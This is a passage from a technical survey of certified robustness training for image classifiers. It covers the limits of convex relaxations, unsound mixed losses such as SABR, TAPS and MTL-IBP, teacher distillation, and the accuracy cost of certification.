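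The table gives upper bounds on the robust error of an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the percentage of test images that the network misclassifies at some point in the box around the image. The exact solver had a time limit of one hour. Where it ran out of time, the table gives the range of values it had not ruled out.

| Training | Radius | Exact solver | Triangle | CAP |
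|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| CAP | 0.1 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |
| CAP | 0.3 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 |

For the adversarially trained network, the solver proved that the robust error is at most 34.37%, but the best upper bound from the triangle relaxation was 61.59%. No method in the framework can therefore give a bound within 27 points of the true robust error on this network. Replacing CAP with the best possible relaxation lowered the certified error by only about 10 points.

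Salman and colleagues also estimated the largest radius at which the networks are robust, using ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest radius at which PGD found an attack was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2. PGD can miss attacks, so the relaxation may not account for the whole gap.

The barrier almost disappears for the network trained with CAP at radius 0.3, where the triangle's bound is only 0.32 percentage points above the exact error. That network classifies poorly, with a clean error of 39.22%, but it shows that training can produce networks on which the barrier hardly matters. Salman and colleagues make the same point, citing the success of IBP training.

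### Convex functions of one input

A barrier proved for particular networks may not apply to other networks that compute the same functions. Baader and colleagues studied whether piecewise linear functions can be represented by networks for which a relaxation gives exact bounds on every input box.

A piecewise linear function of one input is convex if its slope never decreases. If the slope rises by γᵢ at the point xᵢ, a network with one hidden layer can compute the function as

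b + cx + Σ γᵢ ReLU(±(x − xᵢ)).

Each ReLU can open to the right (+) or to the left (−), as long as b and c compensate for the choice. For example, |x| equals both ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and −x + 2ReLU(x).

The triangle relaxation is exact for every choice of signs. It keeps both lower lines of each ReLU, so its lower bound is the function itself. Each ReLU's upper line meets the ReLU at both ends of the box, so the sum of these lines is the straight line joining the function's values at the two ends. This line has the same maximum as the function, because a convex function reaches its maximum at one of the ends.

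Baader and colleagues also analysed CROWN with its lower line fixed at 0. ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and −x + 2ReLU(x) both equal |x|, but on the box [−1, 2] this version of CROWN gives the first the correct lower bound of 0 and the second a lower bound of −2, because replacing the ReLU with 0 leaves only −x. For the bounds to be exact, the ReLUs have to open away from the function's minimum, so that all of them are off there. A convex function with a flat bottom and ten changes of slope can be written as 1,024 networks of this form, one for each choice of signs inside the ReLUs. The triangle bounds all of them exactly, while this version of CROWN does so for only one.

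Fixing the lower line at v instead gives the same class of functions, because x + ReLU(−x) can replace ReLU(x). Standard CROWN switches between the two lines, so these theorems do not cover it. Like IBP, all the fixed relaxations can also handle monotone functions. Baader and colleagues leave open whether these relaxations can handle functions of one input that are neither monotone nor convex.

### The maximum of two inputs

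Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds on every box. The same therefore holds for every looser relaxation, including CROWN and IBP. This is true even though max(x, y) is convex and its exact range on a box is easy to find. Because the function never decreases in either input, its minimum is at the lowest corner and its maximum at the highest.

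The simplest such network is y + ReLU(x − y). On the square where x and y both lie in [0, 1], the ReLU's input lies in [−1, 1] and its upper line is (x − y + 1)/2. The upper bound on the output is therefore

y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2,

which reaches 3/2 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. At that corner the ReLU's input and output are both 0, but the upper line allows an output of 1/2.

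The proof shows that every other network for max(x, y) does at least as badly on some small square:

- A finite ReLU network divides the plane into finitely many regions and is linear on each. Somewhere on the diagonal x = y, there is a small square in which every neuron either never switches or switches exactly on the diagonal.
- In this square, the input of every switching neuron is zero along the diagonal, so it depends only on z = x − y. The neuron's output is then a function of z that bends only at z = 0, and every such function has the form γz + αReLU(z).
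- A function with a single bend is either convex or concave, so the triangle bounds γz + αReLU(z) as tightly as any convex relaxation could. Replacing the neurons with this form, layer by layer, never loosens the bounds.
- The whole network shrinks to a linear function of x and y plus αReLU(x − y). The only choice that equals max(x, y) is y + ReLU(x − y), which has an upper bound that is too high. The original network's bounds were no tighter, so they are inexact too.

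On a square with side s, the simple network's upper bound is s/2 too high. The theorem sets no minimum size for the square, so the error it guarantees could be tiny. This is consistent with the approximation theorem for IBP, which allows errors as small as desired if the network is large enough.

The result also depends on building the maximum from ReLUs. If a max-pooling unit computes the maximum directly, the best relaxation in Salman and colleagues' framework treats the unit as a single activation and gives its exact range.

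### Bounding several neurons together

Multi-neuron relaxations bound several ReLUs in a layer jointly. The difference ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), for example, is always 0, but the triangle relaxation on [−1, 1] allows the two neurons to differ by up to 1/2. A joint relaxation can include the constraint that they are equal.

For max(x, y) on the unit square, the useful constraint is

ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y,

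which holds because x is at most 1. Adding y to both sides gives the exact upper bound of 1. The constraint links the ReLU to y, which a second, stable neuron carries through the layer. An early multi-neuron method called k-ReLU groups only unstable neurons. There is just one here, so k-ReLU still gives 3/2.

The tightest relaxation that handles one layer at a time uses the convex hull of all the layer's input-output pairs, the smallest convex set that contains them. With one hidden layer, this relaxation gives exact bounds on every box, because the output is a linear function of the hidden neurons, and a linear function on a convex hull takes its extreme values at points of the original set. Multi-neuron relaxations can therefore exactly bound max(x, y) and every piecewise linear function of one input on every box.

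Deeper networks are harder. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give an example with two hidden layers and two inputs, each between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|.

If u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. The reachable points are the triangle where u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1 and two line segments extending from it along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). In the triangle, the output is 2 − u₁ − u₂, which is at least 1. On the segments, either u₁ or u₂ is 0, which alone contributes 1 to the output. The true minimum is therefore 1.

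The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) produce the points (2, 0) and (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output is 0. The network never reaches this midpoint, but a relaxation that works layer by layer cannot exclude it later, so its lower bound on the output is at most 0. If a classifier's margin were this output minus 0.5, the classifier would be robust, but no relaxation of this kind could certify it.

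### Errors without limit

Mao and colleagues prove that such errors can be arbitrarily large. For any number T and any convex input region with more than one point, there is a ReLU network for which even the best layerwise bound is off by at least T. Scaling up the output weights is enough to enlarge the error, but it also enlarges the true output range. A second theorem therefore shows that the ratio of the width of the bounds to the width of the true range can also be arbitrarily large.

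Relaxing several consecutive layers together does not remove the problem. A relaxation that covers the entire network at once is exact, since it takes the convex hull of the network's inputs and outputs. But if it covers only a fixed fraction of the layers at a time, even 99%, its error can be arbitrarily large on some networks. The proof takes a network like the one above and separates its two halves with layers that copy their input. With enough of these layers, no block that the relaxation covers includes parts of both halves.

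The result also holds for sigmoid and tanh, which cannot copy their inputs exactly. For these functions, the proof uses a chain of layers that keeps the unreachable point halfway between two reachable ones at every step. Mao and colleagues call the overall result a universal convex barrier and have formalised their proofs in Lean.

This barrier applies to networks, not to functions. The construction in the general proof shows the difference. With T = 1 and x in [−1, 1], its network is

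2|ReLU(x + 1) − 1| + 2|ReLU(x) − 1/2|.

The true minimum is 1, but the best layerwise relaxation returns at most 0. On the same interval, the function also equals

1 + 2ReLU(−x) + 4ReLU(x − 1/2).

The second network computes a convex function with a flat bottom, where both ReLUs are zero, and each ReLU increases away from it, so even CROWN with its lower line fixed at 0 bounds the network exactly. Training sets the weights, so in principle it can avoid networks that are hard to bound.

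### Two ways to make the bounds exact

Mao and colleagues describe two ways to regain exact bounds. One is to add neurons. Suppose that a network's output f ranges from m to n on a given input region. Appending

m + ReLU(f − m) − ReLU(f − n)

leaves the output unchanged. The difference between the two ReLUs always lies between 0 and n − m, and a joint relaxation includes this constraint, so the final bounds are exactly m and n. This is not a practical method because it requires m and n, the very numbers that a verifier is trying to find. Mao and colleagues use it to show that every continuous piecewise linear function has a network that a layerwise multi-neuron relaxation can bound exactly. They contrast this with the impossibility result for single-neuron relaxations.

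The contrast is weaker than it looks, because their theorem fixes one input region, while Baader and colleagues require exact bounds on every box. For a single box, IBP is enough. The step construction used for monotone functions gives

n − ReLU(n − m − ReLU(f − m)),

which also leaves f unchanged. For max(x, y) on the unit square, this becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(y + ReLU(x − y))). IBP bounds the innermost sum by [0, 2], and the two outer ReLUs cut this down to exactly [0, 1].

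Multi-neuron relaxations have an advantage for max(x, y) when one network has to work for all boxes. The theorem does not establish whether they have the same advantage for every piecewise linear function of several inputs.

The other way is to split the input region. If the image of a piece is convex at every layer, taking the convex hull adds no points, and the best layerwise relaxation is exact on that piece. The images are always convex once every neuron is stable on the piece, because the network is then linear there, but they can also be convex with fewer splits. Mao and colleagues prove that a verifier using this relaxation never needs more pieces in the worst case than one using a single-neuron relaxation. For the maximum of ten inputs between 0 and 1, the best layerwise relaxation needs one piece instead of 512.

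This comparison assumes that the single-neuron verifier keeps splitting until all neurons are stable, which may be necessary to guarantee an exact range. To certify a classifier, the verifier can stop as soon as the bounds have the right sign.

Joint constraints are also slow to compute. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) reports that computing them for all neurons adds significantly to runtime, and proposes computing them only for a small subset chosen by a heuristic. Training would incur this extra runtime at every step.

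### From exact ranges to certified accuracy

Certification needs only a positive lower bound on the correct class's margin over boxes of one radius around the data. A function that no relaxation can bound exactly may therefore be easy to replace with one that classifies the data just as well.

Suppose there are two data points, (0.5, 0.5) in class A and (1.9, 0.5) in class B, and the radius is 0.5. The function 1.2 − max(x, y) separates their boxes, with positive values for A and negative values for B. If the network computes the maximum as y + ReLU(x − y), the triangle's lower bound around the first point is 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, so it cannot certify that point. But another network with one hidden layer can use

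1 − 5ReLU(x − 1) − 5ReLU(y − 1).

Around the first point, both ReLUs are off and the output is exactly 1. Around the second, x is at least 1.4, so the output is at most −1. Even IBP certifies both points, so the second network doesn't need a tighter relaxation, though it does need one more ReLU and steeper slopes than the first network.

By the approximation theorem for IBP, a replacement of this kind exists for any classifier and any finite set of inputs on which the classifier is robust, provided the replacement can be large enough. So if a relaxation limits certified accuracy, it must be because the network is too small or because training fails to find a suitable one. The impossibility theorems don't measure either effect.

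The choice of verifier weakens the link further. A complete verifier can certify a network whose relaxation bounds are very loose, as it did for networks trained with COLT. The relaxation used in training then affects certification only through its effect on the weights.

Mao and colleagues suggest that training with multi-neuron relaxations may be more effective, since for every piecewise linear function, these relaxations can exactly bound some network that expresses it. The conjecture is reasonable, but the theorem gives it little support, because certification does not require exact bounds and IBP can also provide them on a single box.

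### Whether tighter relaxations leave more networks to choose from

Baader and colleagues hypothesise that, for a fixed architecture, training on a tighter relaxation has a larger effective hypothesis space, meaning a larger set of networks that training could usefully produce. Tighter relaxations might then yield better networks if researchers could overcome the optimisation problems of tight bounds.

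Part of this follows from the argument of Jovanović and colleagues that if one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, its best network is at least as good. The hypothesis also implies that the best network could be strictly better. The theorems on functions of one input make this plausible, since they show that the triangle can exactly bound convex functions that IBP cannot. The exponential advantage of the triangle over CROWN is less relevant because the 1,024 networks in the example above all compute the same function. They may make a good solution easier to find, but they do not add new classifiers.

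*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* says that networks trained with tighter relaxations have greater representational power. The theorems of Baader and colleagues and of Mao and colleagues concern which networks exist, not which ones training produces. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that the leading recent methods all build on IBP. According to Mao and colleagues, researchers have used multi-neuron relaxations to verify networks after certified training, but not yet to train them.

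Ordinary training cannot show whether a tighter relaxation allows better networks, because a poor result could mean either that no better network exists or that gradient descent failed to find it. A direct test would use a network and a data set small enough to search the weights almost exhaustively for those that give the most certified training points under each relaxation. If the highest count under IBP matched the highest count under the triangle relaxation, the triangle relaxation's larger hypothesis space would bring no benefit on that task.

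The hypothesis also implies that the advantage of tighter relaxations should be largest in narrow networks and shrink as networks get wider, because IBP can make up for its looseness with extra neurons. Testing this on standard image datasets would require a way to train equally well on both kinds of bound, which does not exist yet.

The closest existing evidence is the small gain that Balauca and colleagues got when they continued training IBP networks on smoothed CROWN bounds. The gain shows that the same architecture allowed a better network, but attributing it to the tighter bound would require a control that continued training on IBP with the same smoothing.

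## Why training on deliberately unsound bounds works better

The leading methods for ReLU networks combine IBP with adversarial attacks instead of training on IBP bounds alone or on tighter bounds. The resulting loss is unsound because it can fall below the true worst-case loss. A low loss therefore does not prove that the network is robust, and a complete verifier has to certify it after training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, networks trained this way reach a certified accuracy of about 63%, compared with about 56% for IBP training.

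### Where the guarantee comes from

A certificate applies to one fixed set of weights, and the verifier never uses the training loss. An unsound loss therefore cannot produce a false certificate, though it can produce a network that is hard to certify. The same is true of adversarial training, but its networks are usually too hard to verify, so an unsound method has to keep enough of IBP's influence to make verification practical.

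De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) show in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* that training can leave much of the certification to the verifier. They trained networks with CC-IBP, one of their mixed losses, and verified each network in three ways. The complete verifier had up to 30 minutes per image. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and radius | IBP | Better of CROWN and IBP | Complete verifier |
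|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.00 | 52.37 | 63.78 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.02 | 34.02 | 35.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.05 | 23.58 | 26.39 |

IBP certifies no test images at a radius of 2/255, even though the training loss contained IBP bounds, but at 8/255 it certifies almost all the images that the complete verifier can. The best mixture at a large radius is therefore much closer to ordinary IBP training.

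### SABR: a small box around an attack

*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert et al., 2022) introduced SABR, which applies IBP to only a small part of the allowed box. A PGD attack first finds a point with a high loss. SABR then places a box of radius λε around that point, shifting the box inwards if necessary to keep it within the allowed one, and computes the IBP loss on the small box alone. The method reduces to adversarial training at λ = 0, where only the attacked point remains, and to IBP training at λ = 1, where the small box fills the allowed one.

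The classifier with difference |x| − 2.5 on the box [−1, 2] shows the effect. Its true worst-case loss is 0.474 and its IBP loss is 0.974. Suppose the attack ends at x = 2, the true worst case:

- With λ = 0.2, the small box is [1.4, 2]. The second neuron is off throughout, so IBP is exact and the loss is 0.474.
- With λ = 0.8, the small box is [−0.4, 2]. IBP bounds |x| by 2 + 0.4 = 2.4, and the loss is 0.644.
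- With λ = 1, IBP bounds |x| by 3, and the loss is 0.974.

If the attack ends at x = −1 instead, λ = 0.2 gives the box [−1, −0.4] and a loss of 0.201, well below the true worst case. SABR is unsound because the small box may not contain the worst input.

Shrinking the box reduces the IBP intervals more than proportionally. Müller and colleagues prove this for the average width after a ReLU layer whose inputs tend to be negative. If the incoming intervals are tiny, active neurons pass on their full width and the others pass on nothing, so the layer multiplies the average width by the share of active neurons. If the intervals are huge, each ReLU cuts off about half of its interval. When fewer than half of the neurons are active, the multiplier therefore rises towards one half as the intervals widen. In an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network, about 26% of neurons were active, so the multiplier could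 at most roughly double in a typical layer, but the effect compounds over several layers.

The theorem explains why a small box inflates the loss less, but not why the resulting weights classify better. Measurements at a perturbation radius of 2/255 suggest that SABR restricts the network less than IBP does. About 36% of neurons were active in the SABR network, nearly the same as after PGD training. IBP bounds over the full box left 3.7% of the SABR network's neurons unstable, compared with 1.2% after IBP training and 65.5% after PGD training. SABR therefore kept most of the stability that makes verification fast.

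Müller and colleagues also found that the gradient of the SABR loss is closer in direction to the gradient of the ordinary loss than the IBP gradient is (cosine similarity 0.81 versus 0.56). This is partly by construction, because they used λ = 0.05, which keeps the SABR loss close to the loss at a single point.

At 2/255, SABR reached 79.2% clean and 62.8% certified accuracy, against 66.8% and 52.9% for the best published IBP result at the time. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy from 48.9% to 52.4% but certified accuracy only from 35.0% to 35.1%.

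### How large the box should be

Mao and colleagues tested whether propagation tightness, τ, depends on the perturbation radius ε or on the size of the smaller box that IBP processes. They trained a three-layer CIFAR-10 network with SABR at three values of λ and many values of ε. τ followed λε, the radius of the smaller box, much more closely than it followed ε. By this pattern, SABR with λ = 0.1 at 8/255 would give roughly the same τ as IBP training at 0.8/255. SABR can therefore expose a network to attacks from a large box without forcing its IBP bounds to become tight over the whole box.

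They then varied λ for a seven-layer network at 2/255. Lowering λ from 1 sharply reduced τ and raised both clean and certified accuracy until λ reached 0.4, where τ fell below 0.5. Varying the strength of IBP in other unsound methods gave similar trends.

Whether a smaller box helps also depends on the verifier. Müller and colleagues found that as λ fell, the share of images that IBP could certify dropped quickly. The share for DeepPoly, which is equivalent to CROWN, dropped more slowly but never rose, even though the networks became more accurate. Only the complete verifier certified more images at first, and then its share fell too.

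The best box size varies, even for one dataset and radius. De Palma and colleagues obtained 63.3% certified accuracy at 2/255 with λ = 0.01, using a larger radius of 4.2/255 during training. Their small boxes had a radius of 0.042/255, about one-nineteenth of the radius at λ = 0.4 in the experiment above. At this setting, the small box can even lie outside the target box, where the network must be robust. SABR's success therefore cannot depend on the small box containing the worst input of the target box, although this idea originally motivated the method.

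### TAPS: IBP first, then an attack

*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAPS, which splits the network instead of the input box. IBP carries the full input box through the first layers and gives a box of possible values at the split. PGD then searches this second box for points that raise the logit differences, with a separate search for each wrong class.

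In TAPS, IBP overestimates what the first layers can output, and the attack underestimates the maximum over the remaining layers, so the two errors partly cancel. TAPS is unsound only because the attack can miss the maximum. A perfect attack would give a sound bound at least as tight as IBP's.

Training the first layers requires a gradient through the search for the attacked point. This point moves with the end of an interval only if it sits exactly on that end, so the natural gradient is often zero and changes abruptly. TAPS uses an artificial gradient instead. In each coordinate, an end of the interval receives the full gradient if the point sits on it, and this weight falls linearly to zero as the point moves to the midpoint.

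The final training loss is the TAPS loss times the IBP loss, so training still partly optimizes for certifiability. A variant called STAPS also replaces the input box with SABR's small box.

On a small network, SABR's average error in estimating the worst-case loss was about one-sixth of IBP's, and TAPS reduced the error by another factor of five. TAPS also had the highest certified accuracy of the three. Mao, Müller and their co-authors took this as evidence that more precise estimates lead to better networks.

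### MTL-IBP: a weighted sum of two losses

MTL-IBP, one of three mixed losses from De Palma and colleagues, needs no special boxes or gradients. It is

α × (IBP loss) + (1 − α) × (adversarial loss),

with a fixed α between 0 and 1. CC-IBP takes the same weighted average of the logit differences before computing the loss. Exp-IBP multiplies the two losses after raising them to the powers α and 1 − α.

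Suppose that a two-class network has an adversarial loss of 0.2 and an IBP loss of 5 on some image. With α = 0.004, MTL-IBP gives 0.004 × 5 + 0.996 × 0.2 = 0.219. The other values follow in the same way:

| α | MTL-IBP | CC-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.219 | 0.205 | 0.203 |
| 0.5 | 2.60 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

If the true worst-case loss were 0.3, the MTL-IBP loss would underestimate it for every α below about 0.021. But even a very small α can matter, because IBP losses can be very large. If the IBP loss were 50 instead of 5, the adversarial and IBP terms would contribute about equally at α = 0.004.

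De Palma and colleagues prove that, at the same α, neither the CC-IBP loss nor the Exp-IBP loss exceeds the MTL-IBP loss. This fits the α values they chose by tuning at 2/255, which were 0.004 for MTL-IBP, 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.095 for Exp-IBP. At 8/255, they used 0.5 for all three.

### Whether the range of losses is what matters

De Palma and colleagues argue that the exact form of the mixture matters less than its range. They call a family of losses expressive if it has a parameter α such that:

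- the loss equals the adversarial loss at α = 0 and the IBP loss at α = 1;
- it always lies between these two losses;
- it changes continuously with α and increases as α increases.

Their three losses meet this definition, and so does SABR with λ as the parameter. All four performed similarly after careful tuning. The table lists clean and then certified accuracy, in percent, for the three new losses and STAPS.

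| Loss | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 53.35 / 35.44 | 37.56 / 26.09 |
| CC-IBP | 80.09 / 63.78 | 53.71 / 35.27 | 38.61 / 26.39 |
| Exp-IBP | 80.61 / 61.65 | 53.97 / 35.04 | 38.71 / 26.18 |
| STAPS | 79.76 / 62.98 | 52.82 / 34.65 | 28.98 / 22.16 |

The large gains on Tiny ImageNet seem to come mostly from tuning, because SABR improved by a similar amount when De Palma and colleagues tuned it. They chose the settings using the evaluation images, as was common in the field, so the figures may be slightly optimistic. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* finds that SABR and MTL-IBP have complementary strengths after equal tuning, so the losses are not interchangeable.

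A further experiment tested the idea that a more precise estimate of the worst-case loss gives a better network. On 100 held-out CIFAR-10 images, De Palma and colleagues estimated the worst-case loss by running the complete verifier for 15 seconds on each logit difference. They then chose α in two ways. One choice brought the training loss closest to this estimate, and the other minimised the sum of the ordinary loss and the estimated worst-case loss. The results at 2/255 were as follows, again with clean accuracy first:

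| Loss | α for the closest estimate | Accuracies | α for the lowest sum | Accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 0.003 | 81.93 / 61.12 | 0.01 | 79.95 / 63.70 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.003 | 79.86 / 62.43 | 0.007 | 79.26 / 63.33 |
| SABR | 0.003 | 81.48 / 60.01 | 0.01 | 79.69 / 63.33 |

The closest estimate gave lower certified accuracy every time but higher clean accuracy, and the sum of the two accuracies differed by at most about 1.5 points. The networks with higher certified accuracy were trained on losses that overestimated the verifier's upper bound on the worst-case loss, and therefore the worst-case loss itself. The experiment shows that precision is a poor guide to the best α, but the large reduction in error from IBP to SABR or TAPS may still help.

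Expressivity describes what several successful methods have in common, but it explains little of their success. Every expressive family includes adversarial training and IBP training, so its best member cannot do worse than either on the data used for tuning. But the definition does not imply that an intermediate member should do much better than both.

Expressivity also does not seem necessary at small radii. IBP-R, with its weak IBP penalty, is not an expressive loss. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports that it reached 25.95% certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 26.37% for MTL-IBP and 26.46% for SABR, with overlapping margins of error. IBP-R falls far behind only at larger radii, such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

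Even the best CC-IBP and MTL-IBP results at 2/255 used a version of the loss that is not guaranteed to satisfy the definition, which requires the adversarial loss to be no larger than the IBP loss. The attack searched a box of radius 4.2/255, but IBP bounded the loss only over radius 2/255, so the adversarial loss could exceed the IBP loss.

The loss used at α = 0 also matters. De Palma and colleagues replaced the attacked input in CC-IBP with the original one, so that the loss ranged from the ordinary loss to the IBP loss. At 2/255, certified accuracy fell from 63.78% to 38.80%, although they had raised α to make verification easier. At 8/255, it fell only from 35.27% to 33.21%, and clean accuracy rose by more than four points.

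All these results fit a more modest claim, that the amount of IBP a network needs depends on the radius and the verifier. An adjustable loss lets researchers find that amount by trial. At small radii, the complete verifier can verify a network even when its IBP bounds are loose, so the adversarial loss can have most of the weight. Verification is harder at large radii, and the IBP term needs more weight.

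### Learning from robust teachers

In 2026, two papers improved on mixed losses without using tighter bounds. Both use distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher has the same seven-layer architecture as the student but is trained adversarially, so it is more accurate and almost impossible to verify.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* introduces CC-Dist, which adds a second term to the CC-IBP loss. This term compares the student's features, the values just before its last linear layer, with the teacher's features on the original image. For each feature, CC-Dist mixes the student's value under attack, with weight 1 − α, with each end of its IBP interval, with weight α. It then penalises the squared distance from the teacher's value to whichever mixed end is further away.

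For example, suppose the teacher's feature is 1, the student's feature under attack is 0.8, and the student's IBP interval is [0, 3]. With α = 0.01, the mixed ends are 0.792 and 0.822, and the penalty is 0.208² ≈ 0.04. With α = 0.5, the ends are 0.4 and 1.9, and the penalty is 0.9² = 0.81. A small α therefore mainly trains the student's attacked feature to match the teacher's feature, while a large α also narrows the IBP interval.

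*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduces AD-CERT, which keeps the IBP loss in MTL-IBP but replaces the adversarial loss with a term that measures how far the student's class probabilities on the attacked image are from the teacher's on the original image. This is equivalent to adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, the loss is lowest when the student's logits for those classes differ by ln(0.9/0.05) ≈ 2.9. With ordinary labels, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so no finite gap is optimal.

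The table gives clean and certified accuracy in percent. The CC-IBP and CC-Dist figures are averages of six runs, and the AD-CERT figures come from a separate set of experiments.

| Dataset and radius | CC-IBP | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 / 63.51 | 81.59 / 64.43 | 79.21 / 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 / 34.89 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 / 26.45 | 43.86 / 27.61 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

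CC-Dist clearly improves both accuracies in two of the three settings. At 8/255, only the gain in clean accuracy is larger than the random variation between runs.

The AD-CERT paper also trained AD-CERT and CC-Dist with the same teacher and software. At 2/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 5.4 points higher than CC-Dist's, and its clean accuracy was 1.8 points lower. However, CC-Dist used settings chosen for AD-CERT, and its certified accuracy of 59.80% was well below the 64.43% reported in the CC-Dist paper, so the comparison probably overstates AD-CERT's advantage.

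AD-CERT does not meet the definition of an expressive loss, because at α = 0 it gives the distillation term instead of the adversarial loss. Its results are further evidence that the formal definition is too narrow.

The teachers are almost entirely unverifiable on CIFAR-10, so they cannot be contributing verifiability. At 2/255, the complete verifier certified 1.2% of the first 500 test images for the CC-Dist teacher and 64.4% for its student. At 8/255, the figures were 0.0% and 35.8%. Training with a mixed loss alone therefore seems to miss better classifiers that would still be verifiable, and the teacher's features or probabilities help training find them.

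CC-Dist benefits partly from the teacher's robustness, since it did worse with teachers trained in the ordinary way. The student also has to match the teacher on attacked images. In a test at 2/255 without any IBP term, a student that matched the teacher only on original images withstood AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, on 30.7% of test images, compared with 73.6% for a student that matched it on attacked images and 72.4% for the teacher itself.

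Neither paper establishes why imitation works. The teacher might pass on better features, or its probabilities might make the loss easier to optimise. Much of the accuracy gap also remains. At 2/255, the CC-Dist teacher had a clean accuracy of 88.2%, and its student had 81.6%.

### No theorem for the best mixture

No theorem predicts the best α or λ for a given dataset, radius and verifier. The tuned α for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 rises 125-fold, from 0.004 to 0.5, when the radius quadruples from 2/255 to 8/255. The theorem about τ does not help predict these values because it does not cover the adversarial term.

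There is also no theorem establishing when a network trained on an unsound loss will be verifiable. A complete verifier takes less time if few neurons are unstable and if its bounds become tight after a few splits, but nobody has derived either property from the training loss. Surprisingly, the CC-Dist teacher for Tiny ImageNet, which was trained adversarially with no IBP term, was certifiable on 17.4% of the 500 images tested, a far higher percentage than for the CIFAR-10 teachers.

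Verification is hard for worst-case networks, so a useful theorem would have to rely on properties that the weights acquire during training. Until someone proves such a theorem, researchers have to choose the mixture by training many networks and running a verifier on each.

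## The loss of accuracy and its possible causes

Even with the best mixture of training losses, certified networks classify unaltered images much less accurately than ordinary networks do. Researchers have proposed several explanations: robustness itself reduces accuracy, loose bounds restrict the network too much, certified training generalises poorly to new images, and earlier work tuned the methods badly. More than one of these can be true, so it matters how much of the drop in accuracy each can account for.

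### Current figures

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent, for seven-layer networks from the automated search by Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. They list two networks for each method and setting, and the table includes the one with the higher certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
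|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

AD-CERT, the distillation method from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, certifies slightly more images on CIFAR-10 but fewer on Tiny ImageNet.

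Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Certified networks score about 15 points lower at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and about 40 points lower at 8/255, though certified training does not account for the whole gap because ordinary networks are usually larger. On Tiny ImageNet, the best certified networks misclassify about 60% of unaltered images. *On Using Certified Training Towards Empirical Robustness* attributes the limited use of certified methods to the wide gap between certified and adversarial training.

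### The price of robustness

Robustness must reduce accuracy if the boxes around two images of different classes overlap, because a classifier can assign only one class to each input they share. Even without overlap, a robust decision boundary can be harder to learn. Adversarial training uses no relaxation, so its accuracy gives an idea of how large this loss is in practice.

Robustness could explain about half of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255. CC-Dist's adversarially trained teacher had a clean accuracy of 88.2%, roughly midway between an ordinary network's 95% and the certified student's 81.6%. The true share is probably lower, since the teacher is also smaller than most ordinary networks.

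At 8/255, robustness explains much less of the accuracy loss. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) trained the same small residual network with adversarial training and with four certified methods, then attacked each trained network with AutoAttack. The adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 76.1% on clean test images and 30.2% under attack. The CROWN-IBP network had a similar accuracy under attack, 32.7%, but its clean accuracy was 30 points lower, at 46.1%.

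AutoAttack can miss attacks, so the adversarially trained network may be less robust than it appears. Certified networks must also be verifiable, which adversarial training does not require. The comparison therefore shows that a network can resist known attacks without losing 30 points of accuracy, but it does not show how much accuracy must be lost to make robustness provable.

### Loose bounds and over-regularisation

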